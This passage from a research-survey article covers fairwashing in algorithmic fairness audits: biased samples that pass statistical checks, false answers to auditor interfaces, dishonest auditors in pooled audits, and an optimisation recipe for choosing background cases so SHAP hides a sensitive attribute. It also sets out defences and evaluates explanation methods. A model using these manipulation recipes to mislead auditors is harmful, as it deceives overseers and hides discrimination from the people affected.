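| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | none |

A company could therefore reach 0.8 undetected on three of the seven datasets, two of which had started fairly close to the limit. In the bank fraud data only about 1% of cases are positive, so changing a few records changes the ratio a lot. Doubling the sample reduced the room for manipulation on every dataset. These are best-case figures for the company, since they show the best result from 100 draws at each setting and assume that the company knows which tests the supervisor will use.

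Using several kinds of test helped, because some methods that kept the Wasserstein distance small produced combinations of values that did not occur in the original data, and the Kullback–Leibler tests caught these easily. Stealthily biased sampling did poorly. Of 10,000 samples from Adult, five passed all seven tests. All five were 10% samples, and the best had a ratio of 0.47. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the method is designed to remove the gap entirely and cannot target a smaller improvement that would be easier to hide. Lafargue and colleagues also ran it only on Adult, because it took too long on the larger datasets.

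The supervisor's main advantage over the 2019 detector is knowing the decisions. A false sample can leave incomes almost unchanged, but it has to change approval rates, because that is its purpose. In the loan example, a supervisor who knew that the true rates were 50% and 70% would see 60 approvals out of 100 in each group. By a standard chi-squared calculation, an honest sample would differ this much from the true rates only about once in 80 times. As with FRAUD-Detect, someone with this much information needs the tests only to show that the company misled its auditor, which may make the company liable.

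Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors ask for large samples and not let the company choose the records. If an auditor draws the sample at random from a complete list, the company can't use stealthily biased sampling. To deceive the auditor, it would have to falsify the list or the decisions in it, which is riskier because other people may know what those decisions were.

### Second sources and several auditors

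Customers know how a company treated them, so their experience can serve as the second source in a two-source audit. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) studied how well such an audit catches a company that gives false answers through a special interface for auditors. Their auditor checks some of those answers against the public interface. The two interfaces need not show the same information. For example, the special interface might state a job applicant's sex while the public one shows only a first name, from which the auditor has to guess the sex.

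Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this on Adult with a model whose disparate impact ratio was 0.24. When the company turned about a third of the refusals for women into approvals, an auditor who relied on the special interface alone judged the model fair. Guessing sex from the last letter of a French first name was right 94.2% of the time, so an honest company would produce about seven mismatches in 127 checks. An auditor who checked for an excess of mismatches caught the company 70% of the time with 127 checks out of 750 queries, and practically always with about 340. They also proved that the auditor must not rely on the company's own figures for the accuracy of the guesses, since the company could overstate the error rate to pass off its manipulation as guessing errors.

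Their experiments cover false answers, not selected samples. But a second source that included decisions would give the detector in the loan example the information it lacked, even if that source's data were too incomplete to show the size of the gap alone.

Auditors can also pool their results, but one of them may be working for the company. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, October 2026) considers organisations such as hospitals and employers that each test a language model on their own private cases. They share only the number of cases and positive answers in each group. Adding up these counts gives a good estimate of the model's gap between groups if everyone is honest, but nobody can check anyone else's figures. In one test, an open model from Meta predicted people's occupations from short biographies, with gaps between men and women of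 0.06 to 0.27. The test included 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones, who adjusted their false counts every round to bring the estimate close to zero.

With no defence, the model passed as fair in 97% of the audits, meaning that its estimated gap was at most 0.05. Taking the median of the auditors' rates reduced this to 24%, but it also discounted honest auditors whose cases were unusual. Biswas and colleagues compare each auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones, and give inconsistent reports less weight. This reduced the figure to 3%, and the remaining failures all involved the model that was already close to fair. The defence is aimed at auditors whose reports are inconsistent between rounds, so one who gave the same false report in every round would look consistent. Biswas and colleagues argue, however, that such an auditor could no longer adapt to cancel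 out the honest reports.

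## How far SHAP and other explanation methods can be relied on

An auditor can find that a lender approves fewer women than men by counting its decisions, but the counts do not show why. The lender may say that its model does not use sex and that the gap comes from income or working hours. To check this, the auditor needs to know how much each feature contributes to the model's output. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is widely used for this purpose.

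### How SHAP divides up a decision

SHAP explains a case by comparing it with another one, the background case. It starts from the background case, replaces the features one at a time with those of the case it is explaining, and records how much the output changes at each step. Because the changes can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. This follows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a game among its players. With two features, the score of the first is

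$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1,z_2)-f(z_1,z_2)\big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1,x_2)-f(z_1,x_2)\big]$$

where *f* is the model, *x* the case to explain and *z* the background case. The scores of all the features add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*z*), the difference between the two outputs.

In an invented example, a lender's model uses only sex and working hours. Its predicted chance of approval is 0.8 for all men and for women who work full-time, but 0.4 for women who work part-time. If SHAP compares a part-time woman with a part-time man, they differ only in sex, so sex gets a score of −0.4 and working hours get 0. If it compares her with a full-time man, it replaces his values with hers one at a time, and the drop of 0.4 comes with whichever feature is replaced second. SHAP averages over the two orders, so each feature gets −0.2. The score for sex has halved, although the woman and the model are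 the same and both men have an output of 0.8.

Analysts usually average over many background cases. If a dataset has more than 100 records, common tools in the SHAP library pick 100 at random, so even two honest analysts can get slightly different scores for the same model.

### Choosing the background cases

A dishonest company can choose the background cases to suit itself, as Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, a paper Hara co-wrote, demonstrated. They imagine an audit with four steps:

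1. The company gives the auditor the model's output for every woman and man in its data, without their other features. The auditor finds a gap.
2. The company replies that the gap comes from acceptable features. For a job that involves carrying heavy objects, for example, a model that looks only at height and muscle mass will still favour men.
3. To protect privacy, the company provides full records for only some of the women and men. The auditor may also run the model on any input.
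4. The auditor checks that the outputs in these samples resemble the outputs from step 1, then averages the SHAP scores over every pairing of a sampled woman with a sampled man. The averages add up to the gap between the two samples.

The company cheats in step 3. It picks the women at random but selects men who will give sex a small score. In the example, suppose that half the women and half the men work part-time:

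| Men in the sample | Score for sex | Score for working hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half part-time, as in the full data | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Full-time only | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

With the second sample, working hours appear to explain half the gap, even though women and men in the full data work the same hours. The auditor's check in step 4 finds nothing wrong because the model outputs 0.8 for every man.

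Real data seldom offer such a perfect match, so the company has to balance two aims. For each man *j*, it calculates φⱼ, the average score for sex when SHAP compares the sampled women with him. If the overall score is negative, it chooses weights ωⱼ for the men that minimise

$$-\sum_j \omega_j\,\phi_j + \lambda W$$

*W* is the Wasserstein distance between the model's outputs for the reweighted men and its outputs for all men, and a larger λ keeps the two closer together. The method adapts stealthily biased sampling, but it leaves the gap between women and men roughly the same and changes the apparent reason for it. The company tries many values of λ, runs the checks it expects from the auditor on 100 trial samples for each, and keeps the value that gives the lowest score for sex without failing the checks too often. It then uses the weights to draw the sample of men it gives the auditor.

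Several earlier attacks on SHAP altered the model or the calculation. This attack leaves the model unchanged and uses only genuine records, so an auditor who repeats the calculation with the standard library will get the same scores as the company.

The trick works only on models in which the effect of sex depends on other features, as it does on working hours in the example. If being a woman always lowered the output by the same amount, the score for sex would be the same whichever men the company chose.

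### Results on four datasets

Laberge and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, Adult, Bank Marketing and a dataset of 1,994 American communities, where the task is to predict which have below-median rates of violent crime. The models were random forests and XGBoost, with neural networks on COMPAS and Adult only. In 46 attacks with samples of 200 records, the score of the sensitive attribute shrank as follows:

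| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | about 90% |
| Bank Marketing | Age | about 90% |
| Adult | Sex | about 50% |
| Communities | Share of white residents | about 50% |

A 90% reduction would turn a score of −0.10 for race into −0.01 and spread the other 0.09 over the remaining features. The most successful attacks on Adult and Communities also reached 90%, which Laberge and colleagues attribute partly to luck. In one example from Adult, sex had the most negative score before the attack and ranked sixth afterwards. Drawing random samples for the same length of time and keeping the best one produced much smaller reductions. An earlier method that altered the background records also produced much smaller reductions, and it created unrealistic people and was easy to detect.

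For the check in step 4, the auditor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a Wald test, which compares averages, on both samples. Honest samples failed between 3.8% and 5.0% of the time, within the intended limit of 5%. The auditor consistently failed to detect the false samples. A correct false-alarm rate doesn't mean the tests are good at finding manipulation, and the company had practised against these same tests.

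### What would defeat the method

As with stealthily biased sampling, the simplest remedy is for the auditor to choose the records. She already has a list with an output for every man, so she could pick entries at random and ask for the full records behind them. The company would disclose no more private data than before. It could falsify features in those records, but she could run the model on each record and compare the result with the output on her list. That would expose many false records, but not those where the changes left the output the same.

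The method keeps the sample's outputs close to those of the full data but doesn't do the same for its features, so anyone with statistics on male applicants' working hours would notice a sample without part-time men. The company could make the sample match on those features too, but it would then have fewer ways to lower the score.

An auditor who can run the model on any input may not need background cases. She could take the sampled women, change only their sex and run the model again. In the example, the output would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 for part-time women and stay at 0.8 for full-time women. The average rise of 0.2 equals the whole gap, and the company's choice of men doesn't affect it. A company that expected this test could also select the women dishonestly, so the auditor would still do better to draw both samples herself.

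The published method targets only one sensitive attribute, although Laberge and colleagues report preliminary results for several. It also applies only to "interventional" Shapley values, which are computed by mixing the features of two people, even when the combination is unrealistic. Most tools in the SHAP library work this way. Laberge and colleagues left for future work "observational" values, which account for how features normally occur together.

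A model can disadvantage women even when an honest SHAP score for sex is near zero. If the model never receives an applicant's sex but penalises a job title that mostly women hold, SHAP will give sex a score of zero and attribute the gap between men and women to the job title. The auditor still has to decide whether the job title is an acceptable reason for the gap.

### Explanations by similar examples

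Hara has also tested explanation methods in settings where nobody is trying to deceive. One popular kind of explanation shows the user a similar case from the training data. A model that labels a photograph as a cat, for instance, might present an earlier photograph of a cat as its evidence. This needs no technical knowledge, and an older study found that it gave users more confidence in predictions than a list of contributing features did. But there are many ways to measure similarity. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 of them on six datasets of images, texts and tables. Hara was one of the authors. They used three tests, which they regard as minimum requirements:

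- **Model randomisation:** Rank the training examples by similarity to a case, first with the trained model and then with an untrained one. If the rankings are much the same, the measure is ignoring what the model has learned.
- **Same class:** The most similar training example should belong to the class that the model predicted. Otherwise the user is told that a picture shows a cat because it resembles a dog.
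- **Same subclass:** Merge the original classes at random into two large ones and train a model on those. The most similar example should still come from the same original class, so that a frog does not serve as evidence that a cat is an animal.

The results for five of the measures were:

| Measure of similarity | Model randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |
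| Cosine of last hidden layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Cosine of raw inputs | Failed | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Influence function | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |

The gradient of an example records how the model's error on it would change with each of the model's parameters. Two examples are similar by the first measure if their gradients *g* and *g*′ point in nearly the same direction:

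$$\cos(g,g') = \frac{\langle g,g'\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert}$$

An influence function instead estimates how much the error on a case would change if the developers had left a certain example out of training. It did badly because, like several other measures, it also depends on the length of the gradients. Suppose the gradient of one training image has a cosine of 0.9 with that of the case and a length of 1, while the gradient of another has a cosine of 0.1 and a length of 20. The second image scores 2 and the first only 0.9, although the second is barely related to the case. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few images with very long gradients repeatedly ranked highest, whatever the model was classifying. Influence functions may still be useful for finding the training examples that affected a prediction, which is a different question.

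The figure of 99.6% is less impressive than it looks, because a method could pass the same-class test every time by picking any training example with the predicted label. Gradient similarity favours such examples because an example's gradient depends on its label. In a simple model with two classes, a shared label multiplies the similarity by 1 and a different label by −1. The subclass test is harder to pass in this way, and there the cosine of gradients was only slightly ahead of the cosine of all hidden layers, and results varied widely between experiments. The cosine of gradients was still the only measure that did well on all three tests. According to Tohoku University's press release on the study, *説明可能な AI は本当に適切な根拠を示せているのか* (2021), many existing methods did not meet the requirements.

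In his final project report, Hara adds that the team repaired some of the weaker measures by removing the effect of length. The repaired versions performed about as well as the cosine of gradients, but he recommends the cosine because it is simpler. He also notes that it needs a lot of memory for very large neural networks, and he expected researchers to find workable approximations within a few years.

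### Trees that change with the data

A readable model avoids the need for a separate explanation, but its rules may depend on accidents in the training data. Hara and Yoshida (2023), in *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning*, examined this problem in decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions. Removing a single training record can be enough to produce a different tree. They measure the problem by the average change over all *n* possible removals:

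$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(A(L),\,A(L^{(i)})\big)$$

*A*(*L*) is the tree the algorithm learns from the full data, and *L*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the data without record *i*. The distance *d* is the total number of nodes left in the two trees after removing the part they share from the top down. If the first question changes, the trees therefore count as entirely different.

The standard method is unstable because it always takes the question with the highest score. In Hara and Yoshida's example, two questions classify 90 and 89 records correctly. After the loss of a few records, the figures are 85 and 86, so the method switches to the second question and builds a different tree below it. Their alternative picks a question at random, with better questions more likely:

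$$\Pr(\omega) \propto \exp\left(\frac{2\log|\Omega|}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{\text{score}(\omega)}{\text{best score}}\right)$$

|Ω| is the number of possible questions, and a larger ε makes the choice more even. With only these two questions and ε at 0.3, the first has a chance of about 51% before the removal and 49% after it. Random choices alone could still give two different trees from identical data, so the algorithm reuses the same random numbers each time. A small shift in the probabilities then rarely changes the question.

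To test this on a breast cancer dataset, Hara and Yoshida removed a random 10% of the training records 100 times and learned a new tree each time. The standard method reproduced its original tree in 10 of the 100 runs, and their method, with ε set to 0.3, did so in 72. When their method produced a different tree, often only a small part of it had changed.

On most of the eight datasets Hara and Yoshida used, making the trees more stable reduced their accuracy somewhat on the training data, but the loss on new data was limited. On one dataset, the trees were both more stable and more accurate, possibly because the standard method had fitted noise. Hara and Yoshida also proved that the average change shrinks as the number of records grows. Their accuracy guarantee is weaker for the fast version used in the experiments than for an ideal version that would take too long to run.

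Two trees can use different questions and classify everyone identically, and Hara and Yoshida would still count them as far apart. Their reason is that readers cannot easily tell that such trees are equivalent. Even with a stable method, a company can still try many sets of random numbers and publish the tree it likes best.

### Hara's own assessment

In the project report, Hara says he considers random deletion a basic test because it leaves the distribution of the data unchanged on average, so one would expect nearly the same model. Many learning algorithms do not behave this way. He suggests that stable trees would also make random forests more stable. He and Yoshida are more cautious in their paper, noting that random forests benefit from trees that differ from one another.

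Hara takes the 2021 fairwashing results as a sign that false explanations are extremely difficult to detect. He has continued to work on explanation methods since the project ended, including in his 2025 review. The University of Electro-Communications' notice for a 2025 lunchtime talk, *機械学習・AIをもっと手軽に便利に*, describes his research as aiming to make models more reliable by explaining the reasons for their decisions. It lists the discovery of "diverse" and "stable" knowledge among his research themes.

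Hara is less confident about what users can do once an explanation has revealed a fault. His project also tried to let them correct a model's behaviour, but the corrections often made the model less accurate or changed it in other unwanted ways. He wrote that it was still unclear whether anyone could avoid these side effects even in principle, and that a practical method might take from a few years to about ten.
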